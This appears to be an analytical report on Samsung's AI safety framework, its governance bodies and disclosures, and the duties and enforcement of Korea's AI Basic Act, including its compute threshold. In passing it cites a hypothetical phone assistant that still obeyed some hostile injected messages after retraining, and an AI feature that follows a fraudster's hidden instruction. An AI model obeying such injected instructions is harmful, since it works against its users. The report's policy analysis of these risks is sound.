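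Samsung has published few details about its larger models, so outsiders can't easily tell how far they are from the frontier. If Samsung relies on being behind it, the company should show that it is, and keep showing it as its models improve. A company that doesn't test for dangerous capabilities can't be sure its models have none. Thresholds are supposed to be set before a model reaches them, so having no dangerous model yet is a reason to set them now.

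Other companies have done this. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, published a policy naming four dangers, including cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. It promised to develop detailed tests for them before deploying a frontier coding model.

On balance, the defence excuses quite a lot. It would be unreasonable to expect Samsung to run long biological weapons trials on a phone model, or to protect that model's weights against foreign intelligence services. But the defence doesn't excuse a framework that never mentions severe risks. A page or two could have explained why Samsung's models don't pose them and what would happen if that changed.

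### A promise that takes effect later

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a sample of what those pages could contain. It is a template for developers whose models are well behind the best, with blanks for each company to fill in. It includes measures that take few resources and apply immediately, and demanding ones that apply only when a model becomes too capable.

Under the template, a company treats a model as safe from catastrophic risk while three conditions hold:

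- The model scores below set levels on general benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming.
- It scores well below human experts and leading models on quick tests related to weapons, hacking and AI research.
- Nobody has specially trained it on chemical or biological data.

The company publishes the scores whenever it releases a model. It also forecasts how much more training compute would put a future model over the limits, and discusses the scores and forecasts with an outside auditor every three to six months.

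One of the suggested tests is ProtocolQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about laboratory procedures. Human experts score 79% on it, and OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o scored 57.4%. Suppose Samsung set its limit at 50%. If a phone model scored 35% and met the other conditions, Samsung would publish the figure and carry on. If a server model scored 54%, the demanding measures would apply, even though answering such questions takes far less ability than building a weapon. METR wants the limits low because simple benchmarks measure danger only roughly.

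The demanding measures follow Commitments II to IV closely. The company tests whether the model has any of the dangerous capabilities it has listed, and its testers have to try as hard to draw them out as a criminal who had obtained the weights. Each capability has a matching level of security and a condition for release. If the company can't confirm within four weeks that its security is good enough, it halts further frontier development until it can. It names a person responsible for these measures, gives staff a way to report breaches anonymously, and pays for an outside audit every year. METR cautions that this part of the template may not be enough for companies developing the most advanced models.

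Samsung already runs public benchmarks on its models, so little of the first stage would be new work. The company would have to add a few tests, choose the limits and publish the scores.

The template would also cover a case that the Commitments miss because their definition of frontier AI shifts as the best models improve. METR's example limits are fixed scores, set below what the best models of early 2024 could achieve. Small models have improved a great deal since then, and one built for a phone might now exceed some of those limits while remaining far behind the leading models. The template would require its maker to investigate, whereas under the Commitments the maker could still call it a non-frontier model and test it only for rude or offensive output.

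## Samsung's internal AI governance and later disclosures

In its AI Safety Framework, Samsung names the teams that run the safety process but nobody who can stop a release. It describes more of the chain of command on its AI ethics page and in its yearly sustainability reports. These make it fairly clear who discusses an AI problem but less clear who decides what to do about it.

### The three principles

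Samsung adopted its AI ethics principles (fairness, transparency and accountability) in 2019, according to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Home Appliance Division Obtains Korea's First 'AI Management System Certification'*. That was four years before Gauss. In the current version, Samsung promises to avoid discrimination based on gender, ethnicity, income, sexual orientation and political belief. Under accountability, it aims to prevent risks "in proportion to the level of risks AI may pose". This is the closest the principles come to separating serious risks from minor ones, but Samsung doesn't set out any levels.

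The newspaper also describes how Samsung applied the principles to a robot vacuum cleaner that recognises objects. For fairness, Samsung added more dog breeds to the data as it launched the cleaner in new regions. For transparency, only the user can see what the cleaner has recognised, and the information is deleted within 24 hours. For accountability, Samsung encrypts stored personal data and restricts access to it. These measures are specific enough to check, especially the 24-hour limit. The ethics page has no comparable example for a generative model.

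### From a development team to the CEO

Samsung's central AI governance body is the AI Governance Council. Samsung says it includes departments "such as" the AI Strategy Team, Samsung Research and the Compliance Team, so there may be others. The Council supports, trains and oversees the people who develop AI, and reports important issues to the AI Strategy Committee, which the CEO chairs.

Samsung's sustainability report (2026) adds a lower level of governance, with an AI Strategy Group in each business. The AI Strategy Team plans strategy and governance with these groups, checks how the policies work in practice, and follows regulation abroad. It also runs a risk management system with the Compliance Team and operates the CEO's committee, called the AI Strategy Council in the report. The same team therefore helps plan Samsung's use of AI, checks that use, and runs the committee that hears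 about problems. This is convenient, but a team that has planned a feature may not be the best judge of whether to delay it.

The invented phone model that summarised messages still obeyed four of 390 hostile ones after retraining. If a tester thought four was too many and the developers disagreed, she would presumably go to the AI Strategy Group in the phone business, which could raise the matter with the AI Strategy Team. That team could bring it to the Council, where research and compliance staff would discuss it. If the Council considered it important, it would go to the CEO's committee. Samsung describes only this last step explicitly, and the earlier ones are a guess from the list of departments. Samsung doesn't explain what makes an issue important, whether a tester can approach the Council directly, or whether the launch waits while the issue is reviewed.

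Samsung's *Our salient human rights risks and responses*, an undated list of the company's main human rights risks, also includes AI ethics as part of product responsibility. It lists Samsung Research as one of the departments in charge.

### What reaches the board

Samsung's accounts differ on where an issue goes after the Council. Samsung's *AI Ethics Principles*, an older text that was online by November 2024, describes an AI Ethics Council that reported important issues to the board's sustainability committee. The current ethics page instead lists the AI Governance Council and the CEO's committee, and doesn't mention the board. The 2026 report introduces the AI Governance Council, but then states that the "AI Ethics Council" reports key issues to the Sustainability Committee.

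Samsung updated the ethics page on 26 June 2026. *Samsung Electronics Releases 2026 Sustainability Report, Expanding Water Replenishment Efforts* (小泵, 2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, dates the report's release to the same day, so Samsung can't have changed its mind between the two recent texts. Samsung most likely renamed the council, added the AI Strategy Team, and left some old wording in the report, but issues may also now go to both committees.

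The Sustainability Committee consists of five independent directors, who have less reason to protect a launch date than a CEO responsible for selling the product. But a CEO can order changes to a product immediately, while the directors are further from the work and their rules require only one meeting every six months.

Of these bodies, only the Sustainability Committee has agendas that are easy to find. Samsung lists them by meeting in *Sustainability Committee*. In 2025 the directors met five times and discussed subjects such as investor relations, carbon targets, and health and safety. No agenda item since the committee took its present form in July 2021 mentions AI, although Samsung was telling the public by November 2024 that important AI issues went to this committee. The directors may have discussed AI under a broader heading, such as stakeholder engagement, or perhaps no issue was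 important enough to reach them or the reports were too minor to list.

Even less is public about the other two bodies, the AI Governance Council and the CEO's committee. Neither the ethics page nor the 2026 report names any of their members except the CEO. Neither document includes meeting dates, minutes or cases, even anonymized ones.

### Who could stop a launch

Samsung discloses much more about product quality. In the same 2026 report, it describes a Quality Innovation Committee that meets every month to review the quality risks of new products. The CEO chairs the committee, and its other members include the chief financial and technology officers and the heads of the businesses. Samsung also has an internal certification system that assesses performance, reliability and safety at each stage of development, and the company sells only products that meet every criterion.

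Samsung can therefore hold back a phone, but it hasn't explained whether a failed AI safety test would be grounds for doing so. If the criteria include the results of those tests, Samsung already has the power to block a release over AI safety, and the Framework omits it. If they don't, a phone could pass every quality check with a model that the red team had advised against. Samsung's examples in the quality chapter are mostly physical, such as batteries, power supplies and chargers, which makes the second possibility a little more likely.

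### Checklists and training

Samsung's AI developers have an ethics guide and several checklists. The bias checklist covers AI outputs as well as training data. After discarding biased material, staff follow a feedback process meant to prevent it from recurring. Once a service is running, monitoring and alert systems look for bias and "proactively intervene". Samsung doesn't specify what this intervention involves, so it could range from blocking an answer to sending an email alert.

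The most detailed example in the 2026 report is Bixby, Samsung's voice assistant. Staff write a policy on sensitive words that takes account of each country's laws, social ethics and consumer sentiment. They then build a database of these words, covering subjects such as religion, race, gender, crime and emergencies, and software that recognises them. They test the software by searching for sensitive words, and update the database as social issues change. This is a reasonable way to keep an assistant from offending people, but it would do much less to stop someone who asks for something harmful in ordinary words. Consumer sentiment is also a poor guide to which knowledge is dangerous.

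Samsung has required all employees to take AI ethics training since 2024. The training covers the company's guidelines and global regulatory trends, and there are special courses for its AI experts. Samsung gives no completion rate for this training, although it stated in its 2025 sustainability report that 95.7% of employees had completed human rights training in 2024 (Samsung, 2025). A similar figure for AI ethics would show how many employees completed the required training, but not how much they learned.

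### The safety diagnosis and "dangerous information"

Samsung's safety diagnosis covers the main risks of generative AI, and the AI Red Team is part of it. In the older text, the red team seemed to do this work alone, so Samsung may since have added other kinds of tests. The company doesn't disclose the team's size, its members, or which models it has attacked.

One of the listed risks is "dangerous information", which Samsung doesn't define in its principles or in the older text. The AI chapter of the 2026 report doesn't use the term. The older text is slightly more helpful because it refers to the "generation" of dangerous information, so the concern is what a model tells people, not what someone feeds into it. The term could cover both instructions for making a nerve agent and bad advice about mixing cleaning products. The second is a more likely problem for a phone assistant, but a far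 smaller one. A chemist would have to judge tests for the first, while a list of common household accidents would be enough to start testing for the second.

Samsung had this risk on its list by November 2024, about three months before the Framework came out, but left it out of the Framework's examples. That timing makes the missing definition harder to excuse. The company already had a heading under which it could have discussed severe risks, but didn't use it in the Framework, where that discussion belonged.

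### Certificates for appliances

Samsung says that in 2023 its appliance business became the first in Korea to be certified to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. Asia Business Daily reports that the Korean Standards Association presented the certificate on the 15th of the month, so on 15 December at the latest. But IEC (2023), one of the standard's two publishers, gives the publication date as 18 December 2023, so the Association must have assessed Samsung against a draft.

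Samsung's claim to be first may still be correct, since its rival LG Electronics didn't announce a certificate from the same association until February 2024 (LG, 2024). By then the Association could use the final text. Samsung doesn't mention the draft or say whether anyone has since assessed the business against the final version. Certificates of this kind usually last three years, so Samsung's should come up for renewal in 2026. The page, last updated in June of that year, lists only the original award.

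The certificate covers AI appliances and related services, from planning to disposal, but not phones or the Gauss models as such. It certifies a management system, which means an assessor has checked whether the company has suitable procedures and follows them. A Samsung official told Asia Business Daily that the certificate was significant because it went beyond individual products. It does, but a company that follows suitable procedures can still release a model with a serious flaw.

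In March 2026 the Norwegian certification company Nemko gave Samsung another outside award, the AI Trust Mark, for a service that remotely diagnoses faults in home appliances. Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics' 'Remote Diagnosis for Home Appliances' Service Becomes First in Korea* reports that Nemko's review draws on the EU's AI Act and on ISO/IEC 42001. Nemko Digital's *Samsung Earns Korea's First AI Trust Mark Certification* (2026) describes a joint ceremony with the Korean Standards Association in Seoul. These awards are better evidence than Samsung's own descriptions because certifiers can see internal records that the public can't. But they concern washing machines and vacuum cleaners, where the main worry is not that a language model will help someone do harm.

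### Two sustainability reports

Samsung released its *Sustainability Report 2025* (2025) on 27 June, about four months after the Framework. Its section on people covers privacy, security and product quality but has no chapter on AI. The 2026 report adds a two-page chapter on AI ethics, which sets out the governance bodies, the principles and the Bixby policy, and briefly summarizes the Framework.

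The Framework leaves open whether it covers the larger Gauss models on servers. In the summary, Samsung writes that it applies the Framework's processes and components to "various on-device products", which supports the narrower reading that the Framework excludes those models. Samsung also mentions tools for assessing an AI's effect on fundamental rights, but includes no such assessment.

An outside firm has checked the report in some form. Samsung's *삼성전자 지속가능경영보고서 2026* (2026), the Korean edition, states that the accounting firm Anjin verified it under ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work other than financial audits. This gives little assurance about AI, because the AI chapter has no figures that an accountant could compare with the company's records. In the privacy chapter, by contrast, Samsung reports that it gave advice on 8,897 cases in 2025. An outsider can confirm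 from the report which AI bodies Samsung claims to have, but not that they met, looked at a model or changed anything.

### The training-data summary

The training-data summary that Samsung published on 1 January 2026 is more specific in form. Its twelve numbered points cover the sources, types, purpose and handling of the data, and closely follow the twelve items in a California law on training-data transparency that took effect the same day. Samsung probably published the summary because of that law rather than its Seoul commitments.

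Samsung states that it uses synthetic data (artificially generated data) and that it began collecting and using datasets in 2023. It hedges most of the sensitive points with "may", including whether the datasets contain copyrighted material. Such statements are almost impossible to disprove, and a newspaper that suspected Samsung of training on its articles would learn only that this was possible.

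Samsung also gives one description for all its generative AI and names no dataset, supplier or model. That description covers both the small model that translates phone calls and the largest version of Gauss2, although the two may have learned from quite different data. Samsung presumably has the details already, because its own rules call for a data card for each dataset. It could publish the cards' main entries without releasing the data.

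One trillion "data points" is the only number in the summary that might help outsiders judge the scale of Samsung's models. That total is modest by current standards if a data point is a token (a word or part of a word), but enormous if it is a whole document or image. Samsung doesn't say which it means, or whether the total covers one model or all of them.

### Model cards, test results and incidents

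The ethics page and the AI chapter of the 2026 report contain no model card, technical report on a Samsung model, red-team result or account of an AI incident. Samsung researchers' papers are open to scrutiny, but they describe methods and benchmarks, not the safety of the models in Samsung's products.

Samsung's model cards are internal records. In the older text and the 2026 report, Samsung says it monitors the writing of model and data cards. On the current ethics page, it says only that it provides guidelines for preparing them. This may just be a change of wording, but providing guidelines is a weaker commitment than monitoring whether the cards are written. Publishing even one completed card, such as one for the model that summarises text on a Galaxy phone, would let outsiders see which tests Samsung runs and how the model performed.

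Samsung's disclosures leave a more serious gap on incidents, because the Seoul AI Business Pledge, which Samsung claims to have fulfilled, includes monitoring and responding to them. Samsung has a public procedure for leaks of personal data, under which it notifies users and the authorities and explains what leaked, when, and how to limit the damage. It describes no similar procedure for an AI feature that gives dangerous advice or follows a fraudster's hidden instruction. For breaches of product safety rules, the Korean edition of the report refers readers to the list of sanctions in Samsung's annual business report. An AI failure would appear there only if an authority had punished Samsung for it, and most users would already have heard about it by then.

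### Undertakings after Seoul

The account of AI summits on Samsung's ethics page ends with Paris in February 2025. It doesn't mention the summit in India a year later or any company commitments made there. It also leaves out the EU's AI Pact, under which companies pledge to prepare early for the AI Act, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can use to show that they comply with the Act.

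Samsung may still have joined them. The same account omits the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Samsung signed, so it is not a complete list of the company's promises. The proper evidence is the organisers' lists of signatories, though Samsung could make checking easier by publishing its own list of the commitments it has signed.

The European code has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the safety and security chapter applies only to makers of the most advanced models. If Samsung signed the code for a smaller model, it could promise better documentation without taking on any new duty about severe risks.

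## What Korea's AI Basic Act requires

Each company judges its own performance under the Commitments and the Pledge, but the AI Basic Act gives part of that job to the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT). The ministry can investigate a company, order it to make changes and fine it, though so far it has mainly given advice.

The National Assembly passed the Act on 26 December 2024, seven months after the Seoul summit. The Ministry of Science and ICT (2024) presented it as a way to support the AI industry and build trust in generative and high-impact AI. The government promulgated the Act on 21 January 2025, and it took effect on 22 January 2026, which left a year to write an enforcement decree with the numbers and procedures. *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026), a paper for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, reports that the ministry missed its own deadline of June 2025 and released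 a first draft on 8 September. The final decree took effect on the same day as the Act.

Most of the Act is about promoting AI. The English table of contents from the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) lists articles on data centres, start-ups, training data and support for small firms. The duties on companies are in Articles 31 to 36.

### Developers, deployers and users

The Act applies to businesses that develop AI and provide it to others (AI developers) and businesses that offer products or services built on a developer's AI (AI deployers). Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), a guide from a Korean law firm, points out that one company can be both. People who only receive an AI product or service are users and have no duties. Cho (2026), in *Could you be fined for AI content?*, adds that this also protects broadcasters and publishers. If a television station shows a clip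 made with a video generator, the company that offers the generator, not the station, is responsible for labelling it.

The line between a deployer and a user is less clear when the customer is a business. CCIA (2025), an American association of technology companies, complained about this while the decree was still a draft. It wanted "user" to mean only the person who finally receives the product, not a company that builds AI into its own service.

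Suppose a bank buys a finished loan-screening tool and uses it to reject applicants. The company that sold the tool is a deployer, or a developer if it also built the model. The bank could count as a deployer, because it offers a service that relies on AI, or as a user, because it received someone else's product. If it is a user, it has no duties under the Act, even though it decides who gets a loan.

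The Act also covers AI from abroad that affects users or markets in Korea. Under Article 36, a company without an address or office in the country must appoint a local representative if it passes 1 trillion won in total revenue, 10 billion won in AI revenue, or a million daily users in Korea. Officials expect this requirement to affect only a few companies, such as Google and OpenAI.

The other duties fall into three groups, which the table sets out using Shin & Kim's article numbers.

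| Duty | Articles | Who is bound | What they must do | What they must record or report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Act 31; decree 23 | Companies offering generative or high-impact AI | Tell users in advance, and label generated output | The notices and labels themselves |
| Safety of high-performance AI | Act 32; decree 24 | Companies whose AI meets the compute threshold and two other criteria | Identify, assess and reduce risks, and run a risk management system | Results, submitted to MSIT |
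| Governance of high-impact AI | Act 33–35; decree 25, 27 and 28 | All AI developers and deployers for the initial check, then only those offering high-impact AI | Check whether the AI is high-impact, and if so manage its risks, explain it, protect users and supervise it | A public summary, and records kept for five years |

### Notices and labels

Article 31 imposes two separate duties on companies. A company must tell people in advance that a product runs on generative or high-impact AI, which it can do in a contract, a manual, the terms of service or an on-screen message. It must also label whatever its generative AI produces.

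The kind of label depends on where the output goes. While it stays inside the service, an on-screen notice or logo is enough, and Cho gives the Gemini logo on Google's website as an example. Once a user can download or share it, the company can either add a label that people can see or hear, or add a mark that only machines can read, such as metadata, and also tell the user in text or speech that AI made the content, according to Digital Today, a Korean technology news site. Deepfakes, meaning generated content that people could take for real, must carry a label that people can clearly recognise.

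For example, if an app composes songs, a notice in its player covers songs that people hear inside the app. If people can download a song, the app needs either an audible label or both metadata and a message. If the song imitates a real singer well enough to fool people, it needs a label that listeners will notice, and metadata isn't enough.

Exceptions apply to AI that a company uses only in its own work and to cases where the use of AI is obvious, for instance from the product's name.

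The transparency rules have caused more confusion than any others. 조 (2026), in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*, reported that the ministry's help desk had received 461 online queries by late September, 212 of them about transparency. One complaint is that invisible marks save companies little trouble, because companies have to notify the user anyway. A lawyer quoted in the article thought the duty fell on the wrong company, because a deployer that rents a model may have no way to build in an invisible mark, as its developer can.

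### High-impact AI

AI is high-impact if it meets two conditions. It has to be used in one of the areas listed in Article 2, and it has to be capable of significantly affecting people's lives, safety or basic rights. CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), an English translation, gives ten areas:

- energy supply
- drinking water
- health care
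- medical devices
- nuclear materials and facilities
- biometric analysis for criminal investigations
- judgments with a large effect on a person's rights, such as hiring and loans
- transport
- decisions by public bodies that affect the public
- the assessment of pupils, from early childhood to secondary school

The government can add others by decree.

Under Article 33, a company checks before launch whether its product meets the definition. If it can't tell, it can ask the ministry, which takes 30 days and can extend that by another 30, according to Mok's *South Korea May Regret Being First with New AI Law* (2026).

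If a product is high-impact, Article 34 requires the company to have a plan for managing risks, a plan for explaining the AI's results, measures to protect users, and people who supervise the system. According to the law firm Cooley, the explanation covers the result, the main criteria behind it and a summary of the training data. The company must post the main points of these measures, except trade secrets, on its website or premises, along with the names and contact details of the people in charge. It must also keep records of its compliance for five years. Article 35 adds an assessment of the AI's effect on basic rights, but companies only have to make an effort to carry one out. To encourage this, public bodies are supposed to give priority to products that have been assessed.

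The number of products this covers depends on the ministry's interpretation of the definition, which was narrow in January 2026. The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* describes high-impact AI as fully automated systems that make decisions without human intervention. The government said then that no domestic service qualified, though cars with fully autonomous driving might later. But the definition in Article 2 doesn't mention full automation. A program that ranks job applicants for a human recruiter seems to fit its wording, since hiring is on the list and a low ranking can end someone's chances. Shin & Kim also use recruitment and loan screening as their examples of high-impact services. A company that relied on the ministry's interpretation would lose that protection if the ministry changed it.

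Companies had made only about ten requests for a formal answer by September, according to *생명·안전 침해 땐 'AI 책임' 부과* (Seoul Shinmun, 2026). The help desk, by contrast, had received 117 queries about high-impact AI by the end of that month. Companies may prefer the help desk's informal advice, which is kept confidential, to a ruling that could go against them. The ministry is revising its guidelines on what counts as high-impact and what companies must then do. It aims to finish in January 2027, or by the middle of that year at the latest.

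### The safety duty and its threshold

Article 32 is the provision of the Act closest to the Commitments, because it covers the most powerful models regardless of how people use them. It applies to high-performance AI, which the decree defines partly by a training compute threshold of 10^26 total floating-point operations.

The threshold is a total of 10^26 operations, but some accounts, including Lee's paper, mistakenly give it as 10^26 operations per second, which would describe a computer's speed. If one chip performs 10^15 operations per second, a round figure for the kind of processor used in training, ten thousand chips would reach the total in about 116 days. Reaching it in a single second would take a hundred billion chips.

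Under the version now in force, the AI must meet the compute figure, use state-of-the-art technology, and be likely to affect people's basic rights broadly and seriously. Digital Today reports that a model has to meet all three criteria to come under the duty. Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* described an earlier draft that combined the compute figure with further criteria for the ministry to announce. The ministry has a lot of room for judgment because developers can't calculate whether a model's effect on basic rights is broad and serious, as they can with compute. The ministry has published guidelines on the safety of advanced AI, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, an American government guide for exporters.

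A developer whose model meets the criteria must identify, assess and reduce the model's risks throughout its life. It must also have a risk management system to monitor and respond to safety incidents. The developer must then submit the results to the ministry.

The developer of a hypothetical model that is good at programming might identify a risk that criminals could use it to attack hospital networks. To assess the risk, the developer could have testers try such an attack on a copy of a network, with and without the model. If the model helped a lot, the developer could train it to refuse such requests, block suspicious accounts, and test again. After release, the developer would watch for misuse and need a plan for a real attack that covers whom to inform and how to cut off access. The report to the ministry would cover all of this, and the work would continue for as long as the model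 was in use.

Article 32's requirements are similar to Commitments I and III, but they are legally binding. Article 32 itself doesn't require a company to set risk thresholds in advance or to halt a model that crosses one. Samsung's framework also lacks these parts of the Commitments. In Seoul, companies promised to publish a framework, but under Article 32 they report to the ministry, and the public may never see the results.

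### Does any model qualify?

In January 2026, the government believed that no model in Korea or abroad met the criteria, according to The Korea Herald. This is hard to accept on compute alone, because the research group Epoch AI has estimated the training compute of some of xAI's Grok models at above the 10^26 threshold. Companies rarely publish the real figures, so the ministry could reasonably doubt any one of these estimates, but it would be more surprising if every leading model were below the threshold.

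The statement could still be legally correct, because it was about all the criteria together. A Grok model could exceed the 10^26 compute threshold and still escape the duty if the ministry decided that it didn't use state-of-the-art technology or wasn't likely to seriously affect basic rights. It would be strange to say that a leading model doesn't use state-of-the-art technology, which leaves the effect on basic rights. If that criterion excludes every model, the compute threshold makes little difference at present.

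The ministry doesn't seem to have updated its view since then, although companies have released much stronger models. Some lawmakers apparently don't expect Article 32 to cover these models. On 3 August, ten members of the National Assembly proposed an amendment that would let the state designate and manage models posing a serious risk to national security or public safety. They argue that the present law has only general rules on high-impact AI and no adequate system for managing high-risk models, according to 안 (2026), *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. Their argument leaves out Article 32, which is understandable if the article applies to nobody.

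The Korea Herald also called Korea the first country to set safety requirements for frontier AI. The paper's contrast between Korea's technical threshold and Europe's focus on how people use AI isn't quite right, because the EU's AI Act also has a compute threshold for general-purpose models, at 10^25 operations, a tenth of Korea's.

### Investigations, orders and fines

Under Article 40, the ministry can investigate a company and order it to correct a violation. According to Cooley, it can also order the suspension of a service that threatens safety. Fines under Article 43 go up to 30 million won, or about $20,000.

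Accounts differ on when a fine is possible. The Korea Herald reported that the ministry fines a company only if it ignores an order. The law firms Shin & Kim and Cooley list two violations that can lead directly to a fine: failing to tell users in advance about the AI, and failing to appoint a local representative. Their lists are more detailed and agree with each other, so they are probably right. For unlabelled output or a missing risk management plan, the ministry has to issue an order before it can fine anyone, and the same presumably applies to the safety duty. A company whose app produces unlabelled deepfakes could therefore avoid a fine by adding the labels when ordered to.

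Even this is mostly theoretical for now. In November 2025 the Ministry of Science and ICT announced that it would not impose fines for at least a year after the Act took effect. The grace period also covers investigations and corrective orders, except in extreme cases such as deaths or human rights violations. The duties themselves have applied since 22 January 2026, so a company that labels nothing is already breaking the law, though it will probably get guidance from the help desk rather than face an investigation.

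The grace period can't end before 22 January 2027, and officials said at the outset that they might extend it, depending on international standards and the market. As of mid-November 2026, the ministry doesn't appear to have announced an extension, and there is no sign of a first fine or corrective order. If the revised guidelines on high-impact AI slip to the middle of 2027 and the grace period ends in January, companies could face fines for months under guidelines that the ministry is already replacing. That would be a fair argument for a short extension, at least for the high-impact rules.

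### Amendments

The National Assembly amended the Act on 30 December 2025, before it took effect, with some changes in force from 22 January and the rest from 21 July 2026 (Shin & Kim, *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고*, 2026). The changes reorganised the national AI committee, encouraged public bodies to buy AI products, and provided support for people who have difficulty using AI, a group that the draft decree extended to jobseekers, farmers and others. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* also mentions a definition of training data and a legal basis for AI research institutes. None of this appears to add to the three groups of duties. On the day of the July changes, Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026) noted that industry was still asking for clearer criteria on high-impact AI.

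The Cabinet approved a further amendment on 13 October, Newspim (2026) reported in *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과…데이터 연계·개방 의무화*. From April 2027, organisations that build training data in government projects will have to supply it to AI Hub, a public platform that held 945 datasets at the end of 2025. They can withhold data to protect trade secrets, privacy, copyright or national security.

Bills that would change companies' duties are still pending. Members of the Assembly proposed nine amendments between 22 June and 3 August alone. One would split the labelling duty between developers, who would add machine-readable marks, and deployers, who would add labels that people can recognise. This would address the complaint about deployers that can't alter a model. Another would exempt simple editing, such as colour correction. A third would add AI that assigns work or manages staff to the high-impact list,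 which now mentions employment only as an example of judgments about people's rights.

More changes to the Act are likely, because the government wants to use it as the basis for AI law in general. In November the national AI strategy committee decided that ministries should consider amending the Act or other existing laws before proposing new ones. 세계일보's *정부, AI 입법 기준 통일…초지능·사이버보안 등 7개 TF 가동* reports that members of the current Assembly had filed 477 AI bills by 19 October, compared with 170 in all of the previous Assembly. Defence and national security will get separate legislation because the Act doesn't cover them.

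### The AI Safety Institute

The Korean AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024, a month before the Assembly passed the Act. Article 12 now gives it a legal basis. Its work includes studying AI risks, evaluating models, helping develop standards and cooperating with other countries. The ministry is responsible for the Institute and enforces the Act, so the Institute can supply the technical knowledge the ministry needs to judge a safety report.

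It doesn't decide whether a model can go on sale. Money Today counted 42 evaluated models, all already released, but the count doesn't show how many came from Korean companies or whether any were Samsung's.

Money is another limit. The ministry's planned budget for 2027 would give more than 6 trillion won to AI performance and infrastructure and less than 30 billion to safety and trust, according to figures that a member of the National Assembly obtained from the ministry and 박 (2026) reported in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*. The two amounts don't need to be close, because data centres cost far more than testers. But the smaller one covers all safety and trust work, and it would have to pay for much more of it if Article 32 began to apply to the leading models.

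### Objections from industry

Businesses complain most about vagueness. A law professor at Hanyang University told 조 that people can reasonably disagree about what a "significant" effect is, and that the criteria should be in the Act or a binding decree, not in ministry notices. Start-ups are the least equipped to handle this vagueness. Mok reports that in a December 2025 survey by Startup Alliance, a Korean industry group, 98% of 101 AI start-ups were not ready to comply, and nearly half were unfamiliar with the details.

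The ministry responds that it regulates as little as possible and is using the first year to give advice. A policy head at Amazon Web Services supported this approach, telling a conference in Seoul that guidance should come before enforcement (심, 2026, *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례*). Amazon sells AI services in Korea and has an interest in gentle enforcement, but the argument is sensible. It would be stronger if the ministry had finished its guidance on high-impact AI early in that first year.

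ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), from an American think tank that generally favours light regulation, calls labels and compute thresholds blunt and prefers rules about how well a system performs to reports about a company's procedures. Lee describes a similar worry among critics who want stronger protection, that a company can complete its assessments and documents and still release an unsafe system. Samsung's AI management certificates have the same limitation.

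The objection to the compute threshold seems only partly right, because a developer can estimate compute before training starts but can't measure a model's performance until the model exists. But developers keep getting more ability out of the same amount of compute, so a fixed threshold will miss increasingly capable models. The other two criteria don't help, because they can only remove models from the duty. A model trained with half of 10^26 operations stays outside Article 32 however serious its effects are, unless the government changes the decree.

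### Objections from civil society

Civil society groups think the Act protects people too little. Lee gives the example of xAI's Grok, which in January 2026 let users turn ordinary photographs of people into sexual images. Under the Act, xAI could have faced a fine of up to 30 million won and would have had to label the images, but a label would not have helped the people in the photographs. Other Korean laws do apply, and Lee cites one that punishes making sexual deepfakes for distribution with up to five years in prison. This answers the criticism for sexual images, but not for every kind of fraud or impersonation.

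The size of the fines is harder to defend. The maximum under the EU's AI Act is 35 million euros, well over a thousand times Korea's maximum. The Korean fine would hardly matter to a large company, though concern for its reputation or its relations with the government might still lead it to obey an order. Lee recommends higher penalties, introduced in stages, instead of a longer grace period. The government seems unlikely to raise them quickly. Bae Kyung-hoon, the minister of science and ICT, said in September that Korea was in no position to slow its AI development, though he also wanted companies to take responsibility for the risks.

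A newer objection is that there are no procedures for deciding who is responsible when AI acting by itself causes an accident, or for compensating the victims. Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, raised it at an event in Seoul on 16 November, as reported in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026). One of the summer's bills would make companies set limits in advance on what an AI agent may do and manage the risks of connecting it to other systems. That could prevent some accidents, but it wouldn't determine who must compensate the victims of others.

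## Which of the Act's duties reach Samsung

Of the AI Basic Act's three groups of duties, only the transparency rules clearly affect what Samsung sells today. The safety duty almost certainly applies to none of its models. Under the ministry's reading of high-impact AI, Samsung has to do little more than check each product before launch. Much of this is inference, because neither the ministry nor Samsung seems to have published a decision on any specific Samsung product. The ministry's guidelines are the best official help, but Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* points out that they are interpretive and not legally binding.

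### The compute threshold

The safety duty applies to AI trained with at least 10^26 operations that also meets two looser criteria. Developers usually estimate the training compute of a language model with a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights. When the model processes a token, each parameter is used in about two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more. If the model processes the same text twice, the tokens in that text count twice.

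A model with 10 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore uses 6 × 10^10 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^23 operations, about 1/167 of the 10^26 threshold. A phone model with 4 billion parameters trained on the same data would use about 1/417 of the threshold. Even a model with 100 billion parameters would have to be trained on about 167 trillion tokens to reach it.

That last figure is for a dense model, which uses all its parameters for each token. The largest version of Samsung's Gauss2 uses only some of its parameters for each token, and only those count in the formula. A model with 100 billion parameters that used 20 billion per token would need about 833 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

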